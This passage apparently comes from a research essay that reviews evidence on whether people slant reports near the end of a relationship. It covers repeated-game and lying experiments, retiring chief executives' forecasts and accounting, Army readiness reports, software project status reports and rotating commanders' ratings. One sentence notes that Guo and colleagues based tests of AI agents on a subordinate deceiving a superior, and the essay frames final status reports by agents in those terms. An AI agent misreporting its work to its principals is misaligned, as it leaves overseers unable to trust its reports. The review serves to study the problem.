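| Game | Chance required | Cooperated in first round | Cooperated in last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard, 4 rounds | 100% | 20% | 3% |
| Hard, 8 rounds | 41% | 57% | 4% |
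| Easy, 4 rounds | 41% | 45% | 4% |
| Easy, 8 rounds | 19% | 88% | 3% |

Embrey and colleagues chose the payoffs so that the games in the two middle rows had the same required chance. One game was twice as long as the other, but first-round cooperation did not differ significantly between them. Long games seem to encourage cooperation mainly because there is more to gain from it. The result counts against the common idea that people cooperate in long games because they can't reason back through so many rounds. For the two contractors in the ten-month agreement, the required chance is only 6%.

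The last column includes pairs who had stopped cooperating several rounds earlier and had no reason to start again. It therefore doesn't show how many people would be the first to defect in the last round if their partnership were still intact.

According to the appendix, a 2016 experiment by Kagel and McGee found that teams of two, who discussed and chose each move together, defected earlier than individuals did, although some cooperation survived. The teams' recorded discussions show them trying to defect one round before their opponents without considering that their opponents might be planning the same.

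### Does cooperation disappear in the end?

Thirty games may be too few to show where the drift leads. Embrey and colleagues fitted a learning model to each subject and simulated a thousand games. In three of the four versions, first-round cooperation soon fell below 10%. In the easy eight-round game it could stay above 80%, though it was still slowly falling.

In *Resilient cooperators stabilize long-run cooperation in the finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Mao, Dworkin and colleagues (2017) recruited people online to play twenty ten-round games every weekday for four weeks. The 94 who completed the experiment played about 375 games each.

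For the first week the players behaved as in earlier experiments, defecting a little earlier in the game each day. But from about the seventh day until the end of the month, the distribution of first defections did not change significantly from day to day. Some of what players learned about defecting also wore off overnight. Cooperation in rounds nine and ten was 17 and 14 percentage points higher in the first game of a day than in the last game of the day before.

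The drift stopped because 36 of the 94 players didn't take part in it. Mao and colleagues call these players resilient cooperators. They almost never defected first, even in round ten, and from the second day on they earned clearly less than the others. About 16% of games ended without any defection, as expected if 40% of players were like this and pairs were formed at random (0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16).

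A rough calculation shows how a minority of this size can delay the others' defection. In this game two cooperators earned 5 each per round, two defectors earned 3 each, and a lone defector earned 7 while the other player earned 1. Suppose that 40% of players are resilient cooperators, who never defect first, and the rest defect from round 9. Someone who defects from round 8 earns 48 against either kind of opponent. Waiting until round 10 earns 52 against a resilient cooperator but 44 against anyone else, an average of 47.2, so defecting from round 8 earns more.

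Now suppose the majority has moved forward to defecting from round 7. Defecting from round 6 earns 44, while waiting until round 10 earns 44.8 on average. The chance of a long run with a cooperator is now worth the risk of being exploited, so the majority has no reason to defect any earlier. If only 10% of players were resilient, defecting one round before everyone else would be worthwhile all the way back to round 1. The real majority stopped at about the same place, mostly starting to defect between rounds 7 and 10.

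The 40% figure probably depends on the setting. The payoffs were mild, more than 80% of players cooperated in the first round on the first day, and people who sign up for a month of games may be unusually patient. But the experiment shows that some people still cooperate in a last round after hundreds of chances to learn that it costs them money. This matters to employers because a few people who would do the work properly to the end can give the others a selfish reason to behave well for longer, though not in the final round.

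### Saving a lie for the right moment

Nobody reports anything in a prisoner's dilemma. Experiments in which one person tells another something, and may lie, come closer to status reports.

In one such experiment, with students in Paris, a computer drew 0 or 1 and showed it to a sender, who reported it, truthfully or not, to a receiver. The receiver guessed a number between 0 and 1 and then learned the truth. Each pair did this twenty times, and the fifth round counted five times as much as any other. One sender in five was a computer program that always told the truth. Receivers earned more the closer their guesses were to the truth, and human senders earned more the further off those guesses were.

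In 28% of cases, human senders told the truth four times and then lied in round five, twice as often as the game's equilibrium predicts. These senders did better over the first five rounds, earning 361 points on average compared with 292 for those who lied sooner.

The deception worked because most receivers drew the wrong conclusion from a run of true messages. After four true messages, a receiver who assumes that human senders lie at random half the time will be 80% sure that the sender is the program, and will put the chance of a lie in round five at 10%. The actual chance was about 50%. Of the receivers who had seen no lie by then, 24% grew steadily more trusting and then became more careful in round five, while 57% never became less trusting. Telling receivers what the senders stood to gain made little difference the first two times they played, but they began to learn with more practice.

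This is how the opportunist behaves in Sobel's theory of credibility, building trust in order to exploit it. But the lie came with fifteen rounds left to play against a receiver who now knew about it. Senders in this experiment chose their moment to lie based on what was at stake, and a last round is only one such moment. The experiment is a poor guide to how often people lie, because most sessions required each sender to send nine, ten or eleven false messages out of twenty and let them choose only when to send them.

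### Detectable and deniable lies

People also choose lies by how easily someone could expose them. In *The Way People Lie in Markets*, Tergiman and Villeval (2021) gave one player, the project manager, three cards, each with an even chance of showing a star. The manager announced a number of stars to an investor, who decided whether to invest. The computer then turned over one of the three cards. The manager got 230 tokens if the investor invested and 30 otherwise, whatever the card showed. The investor kept 100 tokens if they stayed out. If they invested, they got 300 for a star or 30 for a blank.

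A manager who announces three stars is exposed as a liar if the card is blank. This is certain if the manager has no stars, and happens two times in three with one star and one time in three with two. Falsely announcing two stars is safe, because an honest manager with two stars also has a blank card. Tergiman and Villeval call this kind of lie deniable.

Half the groups changed partners every round, and the other half kept the same partner throughout. The table shows how often managers who lied at least once told each lie when their cards allowed it.

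| Lie | Chance of exposure | Changing partners | Same partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Three stars", holding none | 100% | 27.9% | 1.4% |
| "Three stars", holding one | 67% | 30.7% | 2.5% |
| "Three stars", holding two | 33% | 41.5% | 16.7% |
| Deniable lies | 0% | 52.1% | 46.7% |

Keeping the same partner nearly eliminated the lies most likely to be discovered but had no significant effect on the deniable ones. Among managers who lied, nearly half of those with a fixed partner told only deniable lies and announced three stars only when they had them, compared with 9% of those who changed partners. With a fixed partner, managers who lied this way earned 203 tokens a round, compared with 172 for the other liars.

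This is because investors punished lies by refusing to invest. After a fixed partner's lie came out, they invested only 16% of the time in the next round, compared with 63% after an equally bad card that exposed no lie. The punishment was expensive, since an investor who knew nothing about the cards would still expect 165 tokens from investing and only 100 from staying out.

In principle, a fixed investor could catch deniable lies by keeping count. An honest "two stars" should be followed by a star two times in three, so a long run of blanks is suspicious. But investors hardly reacted to such evidence, although they became somewhat warier of two-star announcements over time. Deniable lies by managers with a fixed partner rose from 36% in the first nine rounds to 55% in the last nine.

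By the same logic, a reporter who expects to stay has more reason to be accurate in a completion claim than in a readiness claim, because a readiness claim is easier to defend later. Departure should therefore matter most for lies that somebody is likely to expose afterwards.

Tergiman and Villeval didn't test departure directly. They told players only that there would be between 20 and 40 rounds, so that nobody would know which was the last. Still, when managers changed partners every round, each report was their last to that partner. Even then, managers with no stars told the truth 30% of the time, although admitting it left them with 30 tokens and announcing three stars earned them 233 on average. Managers with a fixed partner told the truth about having no stars 57% of the time.

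### The last report to a partner

Hu (2022), in *Understanding Dishonest Behavior*, tracked reporting through the last round of a pairing. A sender saw the roll of a die and reported a number to a receiver. The sender earned another dollar for each extra point reported. The receiver had a 75% chance of winning four dollars if the report was true and a 25% chance if it was false, so a bad result made the receiver suspicious but didn't prove the report was false. There were 218 pairs and eighteen rounds.

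Senders who met a new receiver every round lied 59% of the time, compared with 46% for those who kept the same receiver. The gap shrank sharply in the last few rounds. Hu attributes this to some senders building a good reputation early and exploiting it later, as the theory of reputation predicts.

Lying did not rise sharply in the final round, however. Hu compared senders who got comments from receivers with senders who didn't. Among those without comments, 48% lied in the first round and 46% in the last. Among those with comments, the share rose from 37% to 43%.

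These percentages slightly understate how often senders lied when they could gain from it, because a sender who rolled a six had no reason to lie. If we leave out one roll in six to account for this, a little over half of the senders who could gain by lying in the final round did so. The rest told the truth even though they lost out by it and the receiver had no later round in which to thank or punish them.

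That is a much higher rate of good behaviour than in the New York games, where 3 or 4% cooperated in the last round, probably partly because the games differ. Cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma is risky because the other player may defect. In the easy game, a player whose partner defects gets 22 points for cooperating and 39 for defecting, so some people defect in the last round to protect themselves. An agent writing a final status report doesn't face this risk, because the consequences of telling the truth don't depend on a simultaneous move by the principal. Last-round defection rates are therefore likely to be higher than the share of people who would lie in a last report.

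### Why some people stay honest

One reason people may still report honestly in the last round is that they dislike lying. Tergiman and Villeval summarise a large body of experiments in which people roll a die in private and are paid based on the number they report. Nobody can catch them and nobody else loses, yet some people don't lie at all, and most of those who do lie claim less than the maximum. Researchers have proposed that people are uncomfortable saying something false and uncomfortable looking like a liar. Either discomfort can still affect a person on the last day of a job.

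Hu's experiment gives some evidence of the second. After each report, some receivers had to either thank the sender for being honest or say that it is not good to be a liar. These comments cost the sender nothing. Among senders who changed partners every round, lying fell from 59% to 47%, which is only marginally significant. But generally honest senders who were wrongly called liars became three times as likely to lie afterwards as those who were rightly thanked. A principal who voices suspicion of every report without checking it might therefore make some honest reporters more likely to lie.

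Most people will lie for a small gain, at least in a laboratory. In Hu's experiment, 78% of senders without comments lied when they rolled a one. Reporting a six would have gained them five dollars, but Hu paid out only one round in eighteen, so the lie was worth about 28 cents on average. When they rolled a five and could gain only a fifth as much, about 26% lied. Tergiman and Villeval note that raising the stakes generally increases lying in games where a lie misleads another player. The share of students who stay honest when so little money is at stake is therefore weak evidence of how many executives would stay honest when offered a bonus.

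Concern for the other person also plays some part. In a 1996 experiment by Cooper and others, described in the appendix by Embrey and colleagues, people cooperated more in ten-round games than in single-round games. This suggests that they were looking after their reputations, but a good number also cooperated when they would never meet the other player again. Neither reputation nor altruism could explain all of the results. *Revisiting strategic versus non strategic cooperation* took a more direct approach by telling players in each round whether it was the last. Embrey and colleagues cite this work, along with another experiment, as evidence that people cooperate mainly for strategic reasons.

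Kindness does not explain most of the lies. A manager who holds one star might exaggerate to help the investor, because investing is still profitable on average but few investors will do it after hearing "one star". When the manager holds no stars, an investor who invests is certain to lose. Yet 85% of the lying managers who changed partners, and 64% of those who didn't, also lied at least once when they held no stars.

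Some people may cooperate in the last round because they don't understand the game. If so, their cooperation should fade with practice. In the New York experiment, the share of players who cooperated in the last round fell from 8% in the first fifteen games to under 4% in the rest, so some of the early cooperation was probably error. Confusion is a less likely explanation for the resilient cooperators, who had played for weeks and could see their earnings. In a survey at the end, 38 of the 94 players said that they had deliberately resisted defecting first, even after seeing others behave selfishly.

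All these experiments assign people to long or short relationships. Outside the laboratory people often choose, and their choice is evidence of how they will behave. In a 2013 experiment by Schneider and Weber, also described in the appendix, players could pick how long to stay with a partner. Those inclined to return cooperation were more likely to choose long commitments, and players cooperated more than when the experimenters imposed the same length. If people who leave jobs quickly also report less honestly, this may be partly because less honest people are more likely to choose to leave.

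## Chief executives in their final year

Chief executives in their last year have far more money at stake than the students in these experiments, and researchers can compare their companies' published forecasts and accounts with later events. Accountants call the danger in a manager's final year the horizon problem. Kalyta (2006), in the working paper *Accounting Discretion, Horizon Problem, and CEO Retirement Benefits*, defines it as the condition in which a manager expects to leave before the company's best investments would pay off.

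Suppose a company can spend $10 million on research this year and expects to earn $20 million from it in six years. The spending lowers this year's earnings by $10 million, and probably also lowers the bonus of a chief executive who is about to retire. If she cancels the project, her successor will have to explain in six years why the company has nothing new to sell. Because she is retiring, she has less reason to worry about her record than an executive who is moving to another company.

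A chief executive in her final year could keep funding research and still raise reported earnings by choosing more optimistic accounting estimates, or she could forecast an excellent next year. Both are reports that can mislead. Cancelling a research project to raise earnings is a real decision rather than a report. It may be a bad decision, but accounts that show the lower spending are accurate, so evidence that executives cut research doesn't show that they misreport.

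### Forecasts for years they will not see

The study closest to a status report by someone about to leave is the one on earnings forecasts by Cassell and colleagues. They examined 862 retirements from 1997 to 2009 and compared each chief executive's final year with the same person's earlier years in the job. Their measure of optimism was the amount by which a forecast exceeded actual earnings, as a percentage of the share price. Compliance Week gives these figures from the study:

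| | Earlier years | Final year |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executives who issued at least one forecast | 20% | 35% |
| Forecasts after which the shares beat the market over three days | about half | about two-thirds |
| Overestimate of earnings, as a share of the share price | 0.2% | 0.5% |

For a $40 share in a company that earns $2 a share, the overestimate would grow from 8 cents to 20 cents, or from 4% of earnings to 10%. That is a large change, but the forecasts were already too optimistic in earlier years, when most of these executives could expect to still be in the job when the results came in. Also, 65% of them issued no forecast in their final year, so most didn't use this opportunity.

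The final-year optimism was weaker where monitoring was stronger, for example where institutions such as pension funds owned more of the shares. The optimism was stronger in companies that also cut discretionary spending that year, so executives may sometimes have used the forecasts and the cuts together to raise the share price. *Cannot Afford to Let Go* (Gonzalez, Hagendorff and Voulgaris, 2018) also mentions the study's finding that executives who kept a position with the company after retiring were less likely to have slanted their forecasts beforehand.

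Retirement also makes it easier for an executive to time her share sales. American securities rules restrict her trades less after she has left, and she can sell before the company announces the earnings she forecast, so the reward comes before the penalty, as in the earlier model.

Investors could discount what a departing executive says. Companies announced about 70% of the retirements up to 80 days in advance. Share prices still tended to rise after final-year forecasts, although some probably came before investors knew the executive was leaving.

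An executive's forecast can turn out too high because she slanted it or because she was sincerely wrong, and the American data can't separate the two. *How and Why Do Managers Use Public Forecasts to Guide the Market?* (Charoenwong, Kimura and Kwan, 2020) separates them using Japanese data. Stock exchanges in Japan require companies to publish forecasts of sales and profits, and the finance ministry asks many of the same companies for the same numbers in a confidential survey. Both sets of forecasts were too high on average, but the public ones were lower than the confidential ones. The gap was wider where bonuses made up more of managers' pay, which suggests that managers were setting public targets they could beat. When companies were short of money and likely to sell new shares, their public forecasts were more optimistic than their confidential ones.

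This complicates the result for retiring executives. An executive who won't be there next year gains little from an easy target, and may simply publish what she believes. Her forecasts would then become both more optimistic and more sincere. However, American companies may not behave like Japanese ones. This explanation also doesn't account well for the finding that executives with more shares and options became more optimistic, which we would expect if they were trying to raise the share price.

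### Reported earnings

A company's earnings depend partly on judgement. If it sells goods on credit, it has to estimate how many customers will never pay, and a low estimate raises this year's earnings but lowers later earnings. Accruals are the difference between earnings and cash flow. Researchers use a company's sales, equipment and other figures to predict its normal accruals, and call the difference between actual and predicted accruals discretionary. They look for unusually high discretionary accruals in the years when executives have most to gain. This evidence is indirect because discretionary accruals also include honest judgements and prediction errors.

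Most earlier studies had found no sign that executives inflated earnings before retirement. Kalyta (2009), in *Accounting Discretion, Horizon Problem, and CEO Retirement Benefits*, argued that these studies had mixed together executives with very different incentives. Some executives' pensions depend on the company's results in their last few years, and others' don't. Among retired chief executives of Fortune 1000 companies, Kalyta found signs of inflated earnings before retirement only in the first group. Share prices also reacted badly to retirements in this group, which suggests that investors suspected inflated earnings.

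The incentive can be very large. In an example from Kalyta's working paper, a chief executive retires at 60 after 20 years, and her annual pension is 2% of her last year's salary and bonus for each year of service. With a salary of $1 million and no bonus, she would get a pension of $400,000 a year, worth about $5.6 million. A $1 million bonus in that last year would double the pension, making her $6.6 million richer including the bonus itself.

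The working paper tests this idea on 60 large Canadian companies between 1997 and 2003. Of the 73 chief executives who retired, 34 had supplementary pensions that depended on earnings. In the years that determined those pensions, about three per executive, discretionary accruals were higher by about 0.9% of the company's assets. For a company with $10 billion in assets, that is $90 million of extra earnings. Neither being close to retirement nor having such a pension made a significant difference on its own. The result was also weaker for the last year alone than for all the years that counted towards the pension. The sample is small, but the pattern suggests that these executives were responding to the pension formula, and that the date of departure mattered because the formula depended on it.

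Executives can gain from an accounting choice unrelated to earnings. *Pay me now (and later)* (2016) reports that large American companies lowered the discount rates in their pension plans by 0.13 to 0.35 percentage points when top executives were ready to retire and take their pensions as a lump sum. A discount rate converts future payments into a sum today, and a lower rate makes that sum larger. For a pension of $400,000 a year over 25 years, cutting the rate from 5% to 4.75% would add about $140,000 to the lump sum. The paper found no such changes at companies with strong governance.

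Ali and Zhang (2015), in *CEO tenure and earnings management*, found that chief executives overstated earnings more in their early years than in their later ones, so overstatement may not peak in the final year. They argue that strong results do more for a new chief executive's reputation because investors are still unsure how good she is. They also found greater overstatement in the final year, but only after controlling for the early years.

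An invented example shows why that control matters. Suppose a chief executive overstates earnings by 5% in each of her first three years, by 1% in each of the next five, and by 2.5% in her ninth and final year. The final year is well above the five years just before it, but comparing it with the average of all eight earlier years would not show the increase, because that average is also 2.5%.

Other studies also find the most overstatement early in a chief executive's tenure. *Learning through a Smokescreen* (Cella, Ellul and Gupta, 2014) reports that earnings management is highest at the start and then declines steadily. *CEO Employment Contract Horizon and Financial Reporting Discretion* describes a similar decline within a chief executive's first contract. New chief executives have years ahead in which people could discover an overstatement. If they still overstate the most, a long horizon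 does little to deter overstatement when the reward for looking good comes early.

### Cuts in research spending

Companies usually deduct research spending from earnings immediately but spread the cost of a factory over many years. A chief executive who wants higher earnings this year therefore gains more by cutting research than by cancelling a factory. In *Executive incentives and the horizon problem*, Dechow and Sloan (1991) studied companies in research-heavy industries and found that chief executives spent less on research in their final years. They found no link between these cuts and reductions in investments whose cost companies spread over time, which fits the idea that the executives were trying to raise short-term earnings.

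Executives who owned more stock cut research less, and executives with more equity issued more optimistic forecasts. Concern for the share price could explain both findings. Research spending is public, as *R&D investment, Disclosure and the Horizon Problem* points out, so an executive who owns shares may fear that investors will see a damaging cut and mark the shares down. Investors can't check a forecast until the year is over, so the same executive may exaggerate it to support the price.

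Other results conflict with the finding on research. In *Does Executive Compensation Affect Investment?* (1992), Gibbons and Murphy expected cuts but found that spending on research and advertising tended to be highest in a chief executive's final years. By contrast, strategy+business describes a study of chief executives on fixed-term contracts in which investment fell by 8% in the second-last year and another 9% in the last, or about 16% in all. Investment in capital projects was also lower in the last year of those contracts, which is harder to explain as an attempt to raise short-term earnings.

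### Other explanations

A company that is doing badly may both cut research and replace its chief executive. Huson, Malatesta and Parrino (2002), in *Managerial Succession and Firm Performance*, found that companies' results tended to get worse before a change of chief executive and better afterwards. Murphy and Zimmerman (1993), in *Financial performance surrounding CEO turnover*, concluded that poor performance, not the horizon problem, explained the research cuts. Once they allowed for poor performance, they found that an approaching departure had little effect. They found no sign of manipulation in successful companies where the chief executive retired on schedule. Dechow and Sloan, by contrast, had found no link between the cuts and poor performance.

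Unexpected trouble at the company could also explain some of the missed forecasts. Comparing each executive with her own earlier years doesn't exclude this, because the trouble may come in the last year. Looking only at retirements helps, although some reported retirements are really dismissals. Unexpected trouble less easily explains why executives issue more forecasts in their final year, or why those forecasts contain more good news.

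Executives close to retirement may also run different kinds of companies. If older people tend to lead older businesses with less need for research, a comparison between companies would show low research spending near retirement even if nobody had cut it. Cazier (2011), in *Measuring R&D curtailment among short-horizon CEOs*, found that most of the evidence for research cuts came from such comparisons. When he followed the same chief executives over time, in a broad sample of S&P 1500 companies, he no longer found cuts. The forecast study also followed the same executives over time, so lasting differences between them can't explain its results.

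The successor's behaviour is a bigger problem for the forecast study. *Big baths around turnovers* (2023) summarises ample evidence that incoming chief executives push reported earnings down around the handover, which accountants call a big bath. They can blame the result on their predecessor and recover the earnings in later years.

Suppose a retiring chief executive honestly forecasts earnings of $2 a share, but her successor writes down some doubtful assets and reports $1.80. A researcher would count the forecast as optimistic. Such write-downs could account for part of the increase from 0.2% to 0.5% of the share price. They can't explain the greater number of forecasts or the market's reaction in the three days after each one, because both came before the write-downs. The finding about executives who kept a position with the company fits either account. Those executives may have forecast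 more carefully because they would still be there, or their successors may have hesitated to write down assets while the predecessor they would be blaming was still at the company.

Big baths can also hide misreporting. If a successor takes over before the year's accounts are final, a write-down may cancel out the predecessor's exaggeration. This may be one reason several studies found no inflated earnings before a departure, or even the reverse. *CEO horizon problem and characteristics of board of directors and compensation committee* (Liu and Liu, 2020) reviews several of them. Murphy and Zimmerman found lower accruals around a change of chief executive. Pourciau (1993) found lower accruals and more write-offs before unplanned departures, and Wells (2002) found no upward manipulation in Australian companies, whether the change was planned or not.

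Liu and Liu propose that the results are also mixed because boards anticipate the problem. They cite a 2004 study by Cheng, which found that companies gave chief executives nearing retirement more stock options when research spending rose and fewer when it fell. A 2012 study by Huson and others found that pay committees gave less weight to discretionary accruals when setting cash pay in the years before a chief executive left voluntarily.

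Liu and Liu analyzed S&P 1500 companies from 1998 to 2011 and found that retiring chief executives were more likely to cut research if they had more power or if directors had served longer. They were less likely to manage accruals in companies with larger boards and pay committees. But board oversight could be used to explain any study that finds no such behavior, so it is persuasive only with evidence of what the board did, as Cheng's study provides for stock options.

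Most of these samples end by 2011, so the effects may differ today. *Re-examining and Redefining Bonus-Induced Earnings Management*, a recent paper, points out that many studies of bonuses and reported earnings predate reforms that changed how companies design and disclose bonus plans.

### When the money arrives

Comparing retiring executives whose pay differs can show more about the cause of misreporting than comparing people who leave with people who stay. Zheng and Zhou (2011), in *Executive Stock Options and Manipulated Stock-Price Performance*, studied 402 chief executives who left at 64 or older between 1994 and 2002. Some held many stock options (rights to buy shares at a fixed price), and others held few. Companies usually give retired executives only 60 to 90 days to use their options, so an executive with many has a strong interest in a high share price around the day she leaves.

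Zheng and Zhou matched companies by size and by the ratio of their accounting value to their market value. Over the year before departure, the shares of companies whose chief executives held many options outperformed the others. The gap reached 13 percentage points in the month of departure, then quickly shrank. If the executives exercised a quarter of their available options that month, the temporary rise was worth an average of $2.3 million to each. The chief executives in both groups were retiring, so retirement alone cannot explain the difference. Big baths might explain part of the later fall in share prices, but not the earlier rise.

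How the executives raised the share price is less clear. Companies in the group with many options were less likely to issue new shares, and there is weaker evidence that they were more likely to buy back existing ones. Zheng and Zhou found no sign that options led to inflated earnings or research cuts. Cassell and colleagues found that optimistic forecasts were more common where equity incentives were higher, so these forecasts could have contributed, but the share prices don't show that they did.

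A change in the timing of pay can have similar effects on executives who have not announced that they are leaving. The finance researchers Ladika and Sautner studied companies that allowed executives to use their stock options earlier than planned. The chief executives whose incentives became more short-term cut investment more. Their companies soon reported higher earnings and beat analysts' forecasts more often, and their share prices rose temporarily. Over the next year, these chief executives used 65% more options and sold most of the shares they got. More of them also left voluntarily. Because the timing of pay affected who left these companies, a study that only compared executives who left with those who stayed could mistake an effect of pay for an effect of departure.

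Chief executives who want to stay also manage earnings. Xuan, in *The Contract Year Phenomenon in the Corner Office*, found that they did so more aggressively while renegotiating their contracts, and that their companies were more likely to meet or narrowly beat analysts' expectations. The reward for these executives, as for retiring ones, depends on how the company looks in the next few months.

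A large pension doesn't necessarily prevent misreporting by a chief executive in her final year. Gonzalez and colleagues studied 438 chief executive retirements in which the average pension claim was more than $10 million, about $6 million of it unfunded. A retired executive with such a claim could lose a lot if the company failed, and those with larger claims tended to have successors whose pay gave them less reason to take risks. But a company that misses an earnings forecast by 20 cents a share can still pay its pensions, so the pension doesn't give the executive a reason to make her last forecast accurate.

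Delaying pay can create a problem of its own. *CEO Horizon, Optimal Pay Duration, and the Escalation of Short-Termism* presents a theoretical model in which the best contract defers pay, but the manager's incentives vest faster over time, so she manipulates performance more in her final years.

The pension study is still the clearest case for the importance of timing. Kalyta found signs of inflated earnings only among executives whose pensions depended on performance. Two chief executives may retire on the same day and both be gone when next year's results come out, but if one has a pension based on salary alone and the other's also counts bonuses, only the second can turn a good final year into millions of dollars of extra pension.

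## Readiness and project reports by people who stay and people who rotate out

Army officers and software project managers also send false or slanted reports to their superiors, and many of them are not about to leave, so departure can't be the whole cause of misreporting. But some officers do leave on a known date, and their reports can differ sharply from those of their replacements.

In a military readiness report, a unit tells headquarters whether it could do its job if ordered to. RAND, an American research organisation, says the US Army's reports cover equipment, personnel and training. Much of the system compares what a unit has with an official list of what it should have. Such a report mixes completion claims (the soldiers have taken the course) with readiness claims (the vehicles will run).

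### More training than there are days

Wong and Gerras (2015), in *Lying to Ourselves*, studied how officers deal with requirements they can't meet. Both are retired Army officers at the US Army War College. They talked with scores of officers, including captains at two bases, majors at Fort Leavenworth, staff officers in the Pentagon, and former battalion and brigade commanders.

A 2002 War College study found that the Army required 297 days of training a year from a company that had only 256 days available for it. Even a company that used every available day could complete at most 86% of the required training. In 2012, Army inspectors visited 16 locations and found none where companies preparing for deployment could complete every mandatory task. Yet officers seldom felt free to report less than full compliance, and the slides presented to senior commanders almost always showed 100%.

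Most officers at first denied ever sending a false report. After about twenty minutes, they usually started to talk about "fudging" or "checking the box" and gave examples. One captain described squads of nine in which the smartest soldier took an online course nine times so that everyone had a certificate. Army rules require a superior to counsel each officer every quarter, and three people sign a form to confirm the dates. The sessions rarely happen, so officers invent the dates, being careful to avoid weekends.

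Excess requirements explain why every company had a gap to report, but not why companies hid it, since they could all have reported 86%. One officer explained that a commander who truthfully reported 85% would look like a failure, because every other commander had apparently reached 100%. The Army was shrinking, and officers were competing to stay in. Another officer said that anyone who wanted a long career tried to please the person above them. For these officers, wanting to stay was a reason to misreport, as it was for the chief executives who managed earnings while renegotiating their contracts.

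Wong and Gerras don't say how many officers admitted to what, and they chose their quotations to argue for reform. Their evidence shows that officers of many ranks knew the practice well, but not how common it was. The practice goes back at least to 1970, when a War College study that Wong and Gerras cite found inaccurate reporting to be "rampant" according to officers from first lieutenant to brigadier general.

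### Reports that nobody uses

One captain reported for months that 90% of the unit's vehicles were ready, while believing that they would all break down if ordered to move the next day. The captain thought this didn't matter because the number only filled a box on a slide. Pentagon staff who received such figures told Wong and Gerras that they didn't trust the numbers, and one admitted submitting inaccurate data in an earlier assignment.

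Staying in the job makes little difference if nobody acts on a report or traces a failure back to it. The later loss in the earlier model (*L*) is then zero, so an officer with two years left in a post gains as much from a false "90%" as one who leaves tomorrow.

Officers said they took more care when something depended on the report. One said reports of casualties or of troops under attack were prompt and accurate. Another made sure figures for a commander were right but accepted some error in figures that went only to a staff office. Units in Iraq and Afghanistan had to produce a slide presentation about every contact with the enemy. One captain reused old presentations for similar incidents, and a senior officer said some people avoided the work by not reporting the contact at all.

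This contrast is useful because it compares different reports by the same people, so their character and remaining time in the post don't vary. It suggests that officers misreport more when they think a report is useless. But commanders are also more likely to question figures they use, so the contrast doesn't show whether officers report those figures more accurately because they fear being caught or because they believe accuracy matters.

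Officers sometimes falsified reports to prevent the action an accurate report might trigger. After a bomb injured both a platoon leader and the lieutenant arriving to take over, a captain changed the recorded distance between one of them and the blast. The true distance might have led headquarters to order an evacuation, and the captain feared that soldiers would die if the platoon lost its leaders during the handover.

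### Bad news about software projects

Research on software projects gives more direct evidence about the fear of passing on bad news. In a survey of 561 project managers, selective reporting was related to how much power the executive above them had, how much they trusted that executive, and how well the executive communicated. Managers sometimes made projects look better or worse than they were, but the optimistic slant was what lowered reporting quality.

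Carrier Management (2014) summarises 14 studies of information technology projects with similar findings. Employees put a positive spin on their reports mainly because their superiors had power over them, and honest reporting was harder in organisations that didn't welcome bad news. Guo and colleagues based their tests of AI agents on this situation, in which a subordinate deceives a superior.

In the earlier numerical example, an agent who was certain to stay did better by admitting that the work was unfinished. If admitting this instead brings blame worth a loss of 3, the agent does better by lying, which has an expected loss of 1, even though the agent will still be there when the outcome arrives.

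A survey can't show whether the distrust or the slanted reports came first. A manager may hide problems from an untrustworthy executive, or an executive who has been misled before may become harder to talk to. *The Dynamics of IT Project Status Reporting* (Keil, Smith and colleagues, 2014) describes distrust and slanted reporting reinforcing each other. In some projects, teams thought the auditors' scrutiny was unfair and became defensive in their reports. The auditors took this as a sign of deception or incompetence and looked harder, which made the teams even more defensive.

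Too little checking may also encourage distortion. In a survey of 91 professionals working on government computer systems (catalogued under Anandasivam and Premm), people were more likely to slant their reports on projects that were large, important or lacking in controls. The two findings are compatible if distortion depends on whether people accept the checks as fair, but neither study establishes that it does.

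Experiments can separate these causes better than surveys. In *Keeping Mum as the Project Goes Under*, Smith, Keil and Depledge (2001) tested people's reluctance to report bad news. They varied how much harm would follow if nobody spoke up, but not how long the person expected to stay. A similar experiment could vary expected stay by telling half the participants that they would leave the project before its launch.

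Decision makers can also ignore bad news when somebody does report it. *An Examination of the Deaf Effect Response to Bad News Reporting* (2009), a doctoral dissertation, looks at those who dismiss a warning as irrelevant and carry on. They did this more when they overestimated their control over events or saw the situation as highly political. An employee who expects to be ignored risks blame for speaking up, with little hope of changing anything.

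### Commanders who rotate out

Departure is a more plausible cause of misreporting in one set of military reports. American commanders overseas rated the readiness of the local forces they worked with as red, yellow or green. Wong and Gerras say these ratings often depended on how far the American unit was into its deployment rather than on the local unit's ability. A colonel told them that the ratings dropped to red when he or she arrived and had risen to green by the time he or she left.

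Suppose a local battalion deserves a rating of 50 out of 100 throughout four American deployments. Each American commander rates it 40 on arriving and 70 on leaving. Together, the four commanders have reported 120 points of progress, though the battalion has not changed.

Michael Flynn, a retired general who served in Afghanistan as an intelligence officer, described something similar in an interview with government investigators. *At War with the Truth* (Whitlock, 2019) quotes him as saying that commanders came for six or nine months and that each claimed on leaving to have accomplished the mission. He said the next commander would then find the area in bad shape. Flynn and the colonel were speaking from memory, and neither gave a count of ratings before and after handovers.

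A commander's approaching departure could explain the high ratings at the end of a tour, but not the low ones at the beginning, because a new commander still has months to serve. A low first rating makes later progress look larger, much as a new chief executive's "big bath" of early write-offs does. New commanders may also have an official reason to look for faults early. I MEF's *Status of Command*, an order for a large Marine Corps formation, requires incoming commanders to receive a readiness briefing and to report any further discrepancies 90 days after taking over. A commander can more easily blame a predecessor for problems in that report than for problems that surface a year later.

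Both commanders could also be reporting honestly. The U.S. Army's *Optimizing Army Leader Changeover* says that outgoing and incoming leaders normally overlap for about two weeks, or up to 30 days for commanders, but often can't overlap even that long. New leaders therefore start with incomplete information and may rate a force poorly because they don't yet know what it can do.

The local force may also have actually got worse. Army Times' *Why 20 years wasn't enough to train the Afghan army to win* (2023) describes training by American units that mostly stayed for nine months and seldom gave their successors a thorough handover. The new trainers often knew little about what the Afghans had already learned. John Sopko, the inspector general whose office investigated the training, compared the turnover to an "annual lobotomy".

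People who weren't about to leave also wanted good news. Whitlock quotes a National Security Council official who described constant pressure from the White House and Pentagon for figures showing that the troop surge of 2009 to 2011 was working. Bob Crowley, an Army colonel who advised commanders in Kabul, said headquarters would listen to reports of small problems that a new directive could fix, but did not welcome doubts about the Afghan government. The Washington Times (2017) reports that Sopko blamed overly positive assessments of Afghan forces partly on the withdrawal timetable set in Washington. Those pressures would have affected a commander in the first month of a tour as well as the last.

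If commanders did inflate their final ratings, they might have done so because the last rating shows what a commander achieved, rather than because they were about to leave. A commander who was staying on after a final evaluation would also be tempted to inflate that rating.

### Monthly ratings in Vietnam

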